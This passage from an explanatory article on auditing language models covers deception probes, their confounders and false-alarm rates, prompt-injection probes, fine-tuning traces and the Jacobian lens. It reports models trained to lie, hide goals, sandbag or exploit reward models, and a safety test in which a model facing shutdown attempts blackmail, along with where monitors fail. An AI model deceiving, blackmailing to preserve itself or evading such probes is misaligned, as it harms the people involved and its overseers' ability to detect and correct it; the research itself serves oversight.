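The simplest of these statistics is a difference of means. Researchers run a model on two sets of prompts, for example a set A that tells it to lie and a set B that tells it to be honest. They record the activation vector h at the same layer each time and subtract one average from the other:

d = mean of h over A − mean of h over B

Whatever the two sets have in common tends to cancel out. To score a new input, an auditor computes dᵀh, which is larger when the activation lies further along d. The sets can be very small. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a detector built from a single pair of answers. Its developers had asked a model "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no".

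A linear probe also uses a direction, but training chooses the direction that best separates labelled examples. In the most common version, logistic regression, the probe's output is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(wᵀh + b))

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b so that p is close to 1 for examples labelled deceptive and close to 0 for the rest. The trained w can point in quite a different direction from d, because a difference of means gives the most weight to the entries whose averages shift furthest, even if they are noisy, while training can reduce the weight on noisy entries. The auditor then picks a threshold and treats any higher score as an alarm.

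Firing rates need a set of features to count. Researchers often get one from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. It resembles the transcoder behind an attribution graph, but it reconstructs the activations it receives instead of the MLP's output. If a(k, x) is the activation of feature k on input x, its firing rate over N inputs is

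rate(k) = (number of inputs x with a(k, x) > 0) ÷ N

The auditor has to say what counts as an input, because the choice changes the activation rate. A feature active on one token in 1,000 would be active somewhere in about 63% of 1,000-token prompts if its appearances were independent. The rate also describes only the sample on which it was measured. For instance, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes that the people on its map have a uniform skin colour, probably because of the photographs in the training data.

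The last statistic compares two versions of a model. Researchers run the same N texts through both and average the differences:

δ = (1/N) × sum over texts x of [h_new(x) − h_old(x)]

Here the inputs are identical, so any difference must come from the change to the model.

### Training and testing a lie detector

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a widely copied deception probe in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Researchers pair each of about 200 simple statements with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. They insert the same statement as the model's response both times, then train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement. For a statement about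 the blue whale, the training data might include activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for "largest" or "smallest". The remaining text is the same under both instructions and is not yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, gave this probe, which they call the Apollo probe, a much harder test at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They also trained a new probe, called Did-You-Lie. They told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie, and asked them which country a famous city is in. After each answer they asked "did you lie?" and trained the probe on the activations at the model's yes or no. They set each probe's threshold so that it would flag 1% of responses to a standard set of ordinary requests.

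They first tested the probes on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. Half of the 128 system prompts encouraged honesty and half encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer was probably a lie rather than a mistake. Across 31 models, both probes tended to do better on the more capable ones.

They then tested the probes on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. One of these models treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only responses where the model's chain of thought showed that it knew what it was denying. They did this because a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may repeat it by reflex, and then there is no lie to detect. They surveyed seven families of such models from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of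 them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

Both probes did much worse on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 0.5. The median fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Did-You-Lie. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, the Apollo probe's detection rate would have fallen from 71% to 5%, and Did-You-Lie's from 63% to 31%.

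The activations still carried enough information about lying for both probes to partly separate lies from honest answers. Each probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, fell to 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. However, the threshold was in the wrong place for these models.

The researchers tested whether training had caused the drop by prompting an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret. The Apollo probe still did no better than chance, so it doesn't seem to generalise to this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect. A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected responses whose chain of thought revealed the lie.

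Small choices in method can change the headline figures considerably. The original code for the Apollo probe set its threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average token score. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 73.2% on a role-playing test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports 86.7% from another reproduction. An auditor should therefore ask how researchers set the threshold, and on which data.

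A detector's overall detection rate also depends on the mix of lies in the test set. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed deception from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely detected deception that arose spontaneously. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses from the smaller model were spontaneous, so a detector could miss all of those and still catch 91% of the total.

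### Larger probes, later in 2026

More training data and larger probes have helped a lot. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, most of them artificial. In each, the model's final reply either does or doesn't contradict something earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on guessing what the model believes. Some of their probes combine activations from six layers and many tokens, and the largest is a small transformer.

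They tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In some runs, they also told the agent to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied first "Yes" and then "No" as the answer. They scored each step by the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers, which removes the effect of anything in the context that would raise both.

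In 14 scenarios from a benchmark called SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The best language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning scored 0.977 and would have cost far more to run. The gap was larger at low false-alarm rates, which matter most in practice. On the largest Qwen model, with false alarms held to 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than an outside model did. However, the researchers set the thresholds using the test data, which an auditor of a deployed model can't do.

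The larger probes also worked on some models trained to hide a goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight such models about goals they did and didn't have, and recorded their denials. On five of them, a probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. On two others it scored a little over 0.8. On the remaining model, which was trained to do badly at maths on purpose, it scored 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the model's context included an example of the behaviour.

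One of the eight models recommends a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers. When the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt identified a free user, the probe caught 2%, no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when serving a free user. Whether or not that is right, an auditor who asked only as a free user would probably conclude that the model had no such goal.

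It's also unclear how much the probes added here. Comparing each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", without a probe, gave a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probes.

A probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate, because AUROC covers every threshold and an auditor can use only one. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded agents doing everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and checked the agents' reports against what had happened. Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

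Even these figures are generous, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn of the conversation but detections per run. With 16 turns, roughly the average across their agents, a 1% rate per turn could produce a false alarm in up to about 15% of honest runs. They also fed the transcripts of Google's Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe can therefore detect signs of deception in the text, but not anything Gemini computed without writing it down.

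### When most alarms are false

Suppose a probe flags 99% of deceptive outputs and 1% of honest ones, and the model deceives on 1 input in 10,000. In a million inputs, the probe flags 99 of the 100 deceptive outputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged outputs, or about 1%, are deceptive.

More generally, if π is the share of inputs with deception, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

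share of alarms that are correct = πD ÷ [πD + (1 − π)F]

When deception is rare, F matters much more than D. Lowering the detection rate in the example from 99% to 73% reduces the share of correct alarms only from 0.98% to 0.72%, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share from 0.98% to 9%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the probe would have to flag only about one honest output in 10,000, and researchers rarely test so strict a threshold.

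Such a probe could still be useful because it reduces a million outputs to about 10,000 while missing only one of the 100 that matter. A person or a monitor that uses more compute can then check those 10,000. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct alarms to about half, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two probes trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

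The calculation also affects frequency claims. The probe in the example raises an alarm on about 1.01% of inputs, a hundred times the true rate of deception. If the auditor knows D and F exactly, they can correct for this:

π = (share of inputs flagged − F) ÷ (D − F)

But the correction is very sensitive to F. If the auditor believes F is 0.9% when it is 1%, the formula gives a rate of about 0.11%, eleven times too high. A probe's alarm rate is therefore poor evidence about how often a rare behaviour occurs, however many inputs the auditor tests.

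Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly warn that false positives may be a challenge in deployment, despite their strong results.

### Detecting the topic instead of the decision

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples. If deceptive examples differ from honest ones in several ways, the probe may learn the wrong difference and still do well on a test whose examples differ in the same ways.

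von Klinski and colleagues looked for such confounders in probes from earlier research. In one test, they asked Llama 3.3 70B a simple sum, such as 7 + 6, and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that detects falsehood should rate "[11]" as less truthful. All but one of the earlier probes usually did the opposite, and the exception often had its scores the wrong way round on other tests. Did-You-Lie, for example, had an AUROC of 0.141. The probes seemed to be responding largely to whether the model was following instructions, since in ordinary training data a model that lies is often also breaking a rule.

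The researchers also gave models a role whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther. Most of the earlier probes easily separated false answers given in the role from true answers given by the ordinary assistant, but they could have done this by detecting the role. So the researchers placed both answers after the same flat-earther prompt. The AUROC for Did-You-Lie then fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

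They then trained a simple linear probe on data that included cases where the instructions demanded a false answer, and it scored 0.976 on the same test. This is strong evidence that the training data was at fault, not just the probes' simplicity. But on another model, Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie passed all three of the researchers' tests for specific confounders and still scored 0.171 on the role-playing test, so passing such tests doesn't rule out other confounders.

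Whether a probe passes can depend on what counts as a lie, which is disputed. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, because it may harm a user whatever role the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false, so they treat the Bird Labs model's denials to free users as possibly honest.

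The wording of the training instructions also has a large effect. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On one test of lies told under pressure, the standard prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, and prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. The researchers picked the best prompts after seeing the results, so 0.697 is optimistic. Still, the difference suggests that a probe for "deception" in general may detect only one kind of deception.

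*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) provides the clearest example of a probe that detects an agent's situation instead of its decision. An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has planted there, called a prompt injection. In one case, a user asked when their next yoga class was, and text in the calendar told the agent to send an email first. The agent can ignore such instructions, so a useful monitor has to predict whether it will obey.

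Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B on 280 cases and trained a probe to separate those where the agent took the unsafe action from all the others. The probe used a close relative of the difference of means, which compares each activation with the average for each class. It produced these alarms before the agent acted:

| Case | Number of cases | Flagged before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, and the agent obeyed | 141 | 141 |
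| Attacked, but the agent did not obey | 99 | 99 |
| No attack | 40 | 18 |

The probe separated attacked cases from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.672. An auditor who looked only at the first row would see perfect detection and miss that the probe also flagged every case where the agent had resisted the attack.

To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 10 if the prompt contains an attack and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the agent will obey and 0 if it won't. The unsafe cases average (10, 1). The other 139 cases average about (7.1, 0), because 99 of them contain an attack. The difference of means is about (2.9, 1), which points mostly along the attack entry. Unsafe cases score about 30, attacked but safe cases score 29, and clean cases score 0. A threshold halfway between the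 two class averages is about 25, so the probe flags every attack.

Training the probe only on attacked cases fixes this. In the toy example, the first entry then cancels and the difference becomes (0, 1). Sinha did this with the real model, and the AUROC for predicting obedience rose to 0.763 with the original type of probe and 0.853 with a logistic one. So the activations contained information about the decision, but the original probe missed it because of its training data.

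An auditor may not have needed the activations, because a simple classifier that used only word counts from the visible text scored 0.855. The wording of the task and the attack was apparently about as informative as the model's internal state. When Sinha tested the monitors on a different set of tasks, a probe on activations scored 0.837 and the text classifier 0.717, but that set had only 15 unsafe cases.

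The effect of a flawed training set also varies by model. With the original kind of training data, a probe on Mistral-7B learned to predict obedience (AUROC 0.835), but usually gave clean cases higher scores than attacked cases that the agent resisted. On a third model, OLMo-2-7B, the probe learned both distinctions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe validated on one model measures the same thing on another, and should report results separately for attacked and clean cases.

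### Does the model use what the probe detects?

Even a probe without confounders might detect something the model never uses, like r, the unused copy of q in the earlier toy example.

To test whether a direction matters, researchers can add it to the activations, which is called steering, or remove it, which is called ablation. For a direction d, these operations are

steering: h becomes h + αd

ablation: h becomes h − (dᵀh ÷ dᵀd) d

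where α sets the strength of the push. If d represents an intention to deceive, steering along it should make the model deceive more often, and ablating it should make the model deceive less often. The researchers should also repeat the test with comparison directions, because any large enough change can disrupt a model.

Neither test is conclusive alone. Like suppressing features in the Dallas example, steering shows only that a direction can influence the output. Ablation can change nothing because the model holds the same information elsewhere. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that predicted deception, removed it and searched again. They found about 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A probe's direction is therefore one of many that predict deception, so an auditor shouldn't call it "the"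 deception direction or expect removing it to make a model honest.

Sometimes it is easier to test a hypothesis by changing the input. The activation atlas, the map of averaged image activations described earlier, helped explain why adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could make a network label it a great white shark. Its creators used the map to guess what the network was confusing, then tested the guess with the altered photograph.

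### Finding out what a model was trained on

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, combined an average with this kind of test. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Some of the models had learned to state false facts about baking cakes or other subjects, some had learned to give bad medical or financial advice, and one had learned to express love for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

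The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each fine-tuned model and its original version. They averaged the differences in activations at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. The averages reflected fine-tuning topics such as cakes and cats, even though the texts were unrelated to them. To turn an average into words, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded the model's most likely next tokens. For the model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Depending on the type of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data.

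They also steered the fine-tuned models with the averages. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model produced a title about the science of baking, and the cat model wrote about a cosy coffee for cats.

To measure how much this would help an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave the results to a language model acting as an investigator, without any hint about the training data. With the activation results and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An investigator that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. When the grading required specific facts about the training, the success rates were 30% with the activation results and 1% without them.

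One trace of one model can't provide this evidence. A trace of the fine-tuned model on a web page would include the effect of fine-tuning, but you couldn't tell from the trace which part was new. Tracing the same page through both models would show the constant shift mixed with changes specific to that page. Suppose the page-specific changes are typically ten times as large as the shift and vary independently from page to page. Averaging over 10,000 pages makes them 100 times smaller, which is a tenth of the size of the shift.

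The researchers then tested whether the shift affected the models' predictions. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the old model:

h becomes P h_old + (I − P) h_new, where P = δδᵀ ÷ δᵀδ

This made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Replacing the part along directions taken from ordinary chat had an effect close to zero in most cases. The first replacement also made two of the models better at predicting unrelated text. So the shift helped with the fine-tuning data and hurt elsewhere, which suggests that the models had overfitted by learning to represent the same subject constantly, because every training example was about it. The result for unrelated text was unclear in the third model, where replacing activations along almost any direction did some damage.

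The method needs an earlier version of the model, but not necessarily the one from immediately before the fine-tuning. The investigator did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant.

A bigger limitation is that the trace is easy to dilute. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the general subject, although the models still learned the false facts to varying degrees. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. Commercial developers usually train on broad mixtures of data, so the 91% success rate probably overstates what an auditor could achieve on their models. Finding a trace is good evidence of narrow training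 on that subject, but a model without one could still have learned something its developer wants to hide.

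## Can an average over many inputs be used to read one input?

An average over many inputs can help an auditor read a single activation, if they treat the result as a hypothesis to test. The best-known example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Researchers average over about 1,000 prompts to build a fixed translator, then use it to turn one activation into a ranked list of words. On Claude models, these lists often include steps in the model's reasoning that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the average can leave out what is specific to the prompt being investigated, and a word on the list may have nothing to do with the output.

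### From an activation to a list of words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older method called the logit lens. A transformer scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final residual-stream vector by a fixed matrix, W. The logit lens multiplies an earlier layer's vector by W instead, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works fairly well near the end of the network but often produces gibberish earlier on, because later layers change how the model encodes information.

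The J-lens adds an estimate of what those layers do. The estimate comes from the Jacobian, the same kind of matrix of sensitivities that gives a network's Lyapunov exponents. Here, the entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final vector per unit of a very small change in entry j of the vector at layer ℓ. Because of attention, a change at token position t can affect the final vector at t and at every later position t′. The J-lens averages over all of these:

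J(ℓ) = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t)

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the text models train on. This gave them one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, an auditor computes

scores = W × norm[J(ℓ) h]

where "norm" is the model's final rescaling step, and sorts the tokens by score. The top words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

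*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top concept from layer 22 to layer 24.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods more systematically, using six sets of prompts that each require a known but unstated step. The J-lens found the step more reliably than the logit lens in all six sets, though the margin was small in two. It also beat the tuned lens, for which researchers train a translator at each layer to predict the model's final output. The tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the unstated step. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from a little over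 a third of the way through the network.

### What survives the average?

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first reflects a general tendency to agree, and the second is positive when the first of two options is correct. Prompt A tells the model to answer "yes" if the first option is correct, and prompt B tells it to answer "no". The table gives the effect of one unit of each entry on the score for "yes":

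| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | +1 | +2 |
| Prompt B | +1 | −2 |
| Average | +1 | 0 |

The average correctly shows that the second entry doesn't mean "yes" in general. An auditor who used only the Jacobian from prompt A would read that entry as "yes" on every prompt, including prompt B, where it leads to "no".

Suppose the auditor wants to know why the model answered "yes" on prompt A, where the activation was (−0.5, 1). The Jacobian for prompt A gives −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so the activation favoured "yes". The average gives −0.5 + 0 = −0.5, so the activation seems to count against "yes". The lens leaves out the second component's contribution, which produced the answer.

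A rare effect can have an average close to zero even when no opposite effects cancel it. If the second entry has an effect of 2 on one prompt in 1,000 and no effect on the others, its average effect is 0.002.

In October, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out more generally which effects survive. For a direction v of length 1,

size of J(ℓ)v = a × ρ(τ) × ρ(c)

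Here a is the average size of v's effect on the final vectors, ρ(τ) is the fraction that remains after averaging over later token positions, and ρ(c) is the fraction that remains after averaging over prompts. The toy example has only one output position, so ρ(τ) is 1. The first entry scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the second scores 2 × 1 × 0 = 0.

So the lens gives more weight to directions whose effects are large, steady from token to token and consistent between prompts. The topic of a document is usually steady, while the part of speech often changes from one word to the next. The factor a is closely related to the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, since ln a divided by the number of remaining layers is an effective exponent for v. But the exponent doesn't require consistency between prompts, and it would give the second entry more weight than the first if calculated on prompt A alone.

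The theory also explains how the lens can find important directions that account for little of the variation in activations. A direction can have a strong, consistent effect on the output even if the activations rarely vary much along it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the words active at any one time explained less than 10% of the variance.

Ostrow and colleagues checked the theory on four open language models, where the lens's main directions were more consistent than random ones on new text. They then trained small transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables. When they varied how long-lasting, steady or consistent the variables were, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in almost every run. When they made the meaning of one variable's signal depend entirely on context, the theory predicted that its consistency would fall to zero, but the transformers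 still handled it fairly consistently. The lens may therefore miss less in a real network than the toy example suggests.

The tests on the open models used only one dataset, one layer and one range of token distances. The theory describes which directions the lens favours, so it can't establish that a word on the list caused a particular answer.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

As with a probe, researchers have to intervene to find out whether a model uses a word on the list. Each token has its own lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly an activation contained two of these vectors, swapped the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

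They made this swap while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated step like this, the swap produced the answer they predicted 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might already contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate step worked about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used that step before it had worked out the answer.

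They also tested how much of the reasoning depends on the lens vectors. For 90 prompts, they made a probe for the unstated step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it, without using the lens. They split the probe into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the lens part.

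A failed swap is weaker evidence. The researchers applied the same swaps to questions that use a concept in different ways, such as asking for the capital, language or continent of a country. At ordinary strength, 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, and at double strength 101 did. Country swaps worked 42 out of 48 times at ordinary strength, while number swaps never worked. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or the lens vectors for numbers may poorly match how it represents them.

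A training experiment provides further evidence that these directions affect behaviour. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and trained it to write reflections on the ethical principles involved. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. Removing the lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

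### Present but unused, or used but absent

A model may use a word in the lens for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to continue the passage or answer a question about its language.

They then replaced "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They saw the same pattern across eight passages. An auditor who saw "Spanish" in the lens during the second task might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it caused the model to write in Spanish.

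A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. The model could continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width, which requires some measure of line length, yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. So the model had the information in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

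This matters for safety because a harmful behaviour might work like line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour could bypass the part of the activation the lens reads. They also note that the basic lens can show only single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so it appears as "black", and an auditor has to guess the rest.

### Reading a model during a safety test

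In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The last two suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

To find out whether this affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, both with and without the vectors. Removing them reduced the share of runs in which the model described the scenario as a test in its written reasoning from 71% to 3%. Attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180.

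The intervention shows that these directions helped to prevent blackmail, but not exactly how. Removing the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. So the result might depend on the written reasoning rather than on silent recognition. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

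The lens also revealed a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The model exploited biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and hid that it was doing so. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on unrelated questions. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the goal, and the logit lens found neither in the model with the goal.

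This is impressive, but the researchers already knew the goal when they chose which words to count. Narrow training may also have made the goal unusually easy to find, as with the fine-tuned models that Minder and colleagues studied.

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to search many words. Reading the top ten words at each of 25 layers for every token of a 1,000-token transcript gives 250,000 entries. A few are likely to look sinister by chance, so the auditor should run the same search on harmless transcripts for comparison.

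### Reviews and replications

Anthropic invited an outside interpretability researcher to review the work publicly. The reviewer's group reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using an average over only 25 prompts. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that even ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit and tuned lenses on Sonnet 4.5. But on some of the Qwen prompts the reviewer examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, which made the evidence for separate steps less clear. The reviewer considered the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and wanted more data on false positives.

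A preregistered test used a smaller Qwen model that had learned to follow hints without mentioning them. The lens detected some of this hidden behaviour, but it did not beat a simple word-frequency classifier by the margin set in advance.

The J-lens seemed to do much worse in a test on GPT-2. The test used 60 prompts and compared how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting the J-lens on five times as much text made little difference.

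The test rewards a lens for predicting the next token, so this result is not a failure to replicate the main findings. A lens that shows "spider" while the model is working towards "8" reveals a useful step but predicts the next token badly. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at this on Sonnet 4.5 too.

The J-lens also did worse in a second GPT-2 test, and this result is harder to dismiss. The test compared predictions of tokens one to five places ahead, which the J-lens might be expected to do well because it averages over later positions. But the test measured which words came later in the text, not which unstated steps the model used to produce them.

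Separate measurements on GPT-2 Medium point to a possible cause. In the average Jacobian, a few directions were about ten times stronger than the path that simply carries the residual stream forward, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Replacing J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a chosen number, improved next-token predictions at every layer. At layer 12, the corrected lens scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275. Since

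(J + λI)h = Jh + λh

the correction amounts to blending the J-lens with the logit lens.

The same measurements suggest that the lens takes little computation to run. Averaging over 100 prompts took 40 minutes on a single graphics processor. After that, checking for 1,000 chosen words at five layers would add less than 2% to the model's computation for each token, while scoring the whole vocabulary at one layer would add about 17%. An auditor could therefore check a short list of words on every input and score the whole vocabulary only in suspicious cases.

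Model size might explain some of the difference between GPT-2 and Claude, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the different tests. The lens gave a sensible result on the four-billion-parameter Gemma, though only on one chosen example, and swaps worked less often on Haiku than on the larger Claude models. On the future-token test, the J-lens trailed by about 8 to 9 units of log-probability in GPT-2 Small and by 5 to 7 in GPT-2 Medium. The smaller gap in the larger model is consistent with an effect of size, but this comparison covers only two models. GPT-2 may also be too weak to take some of these unstated steps, in which case the lens would have nothing to find. A fair test would use several sizes of one model family, give each model questions it can answer, and repeat the swaps.

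### Training a model to describe an activation

Natural language autoencoders also learn from many activations how to read one, but they write a description instead of applying an average. One model describes an activation in ordinary text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Researchers train the two together, then give the first model a new activation and read its description.

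A description can express a relationship that a list of words can't. For instance, "the user suspects the assistant" and "the assistant suspects the user" could produce the same list. But the two models could develop a private code. The first might include a storm in its description whenever some unrelated quantity was high, and the second could learn to rebuild the activation accurately from that clue, even though the description was false.

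Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods on about 94,000 activations from audits of Claude Opus 4.6. Based on the autoencoder's descriptions, 198 were flagged as signs that the model had detected it was in a test but hadn't mentioned it. A simple J-lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" separated these from 594 unflagged activations with an AUROC of 0.853. This agreement makes it less likely that either method is picking up only noise, but the AUROC measures how well the J-lens matches the autoencoder, not how often either is right.

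An AI agent also used each tool to judge 18 claims about what a model was representing in six transcripts. Another language model scored the agent's answers and evidence out of ten. The agent did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder on four transcripts and much worse on two. In one of those two, the model had replied in Russian to a message in English, and the agent scored 6.0 with the J-lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder.

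According to the autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed no Russian-related words that early. But the answer key came from the original autoencoder study, so the comparison favoured the autoencoder. The J-lens may have missed something real, or the autoencoder may have described something that wasn't there. To find out which, an auditor could look, without using either tool, for a direction that represents a Russian user, remove it from the early tokens, and see whether the model still replies in Russian.

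## When does an average hide how the model works?

An average hides how a model works when the model processes similar-looking prompts through different circuits. This happens even on the simple task of choosing which of two names should finish a sentence. When researchers traced this task one prompt at a time in GPT-2 Small, they found two distinct groups of circuits, depending on which name came first. An average over both groups mixes the two and may not match the circuit for any single prompt. Averages within each group are much more informative, so an auditor should look for groups before averaging.

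### Twenty-six heads and one average

In the indirect object identification task, a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the recipient. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 such sentences. It rated the recipient's name as more likely than the other name 99.3% of the time.

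A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and writing the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that seemed to carry out these steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and others use this to steer attention away from that name. Heads called name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

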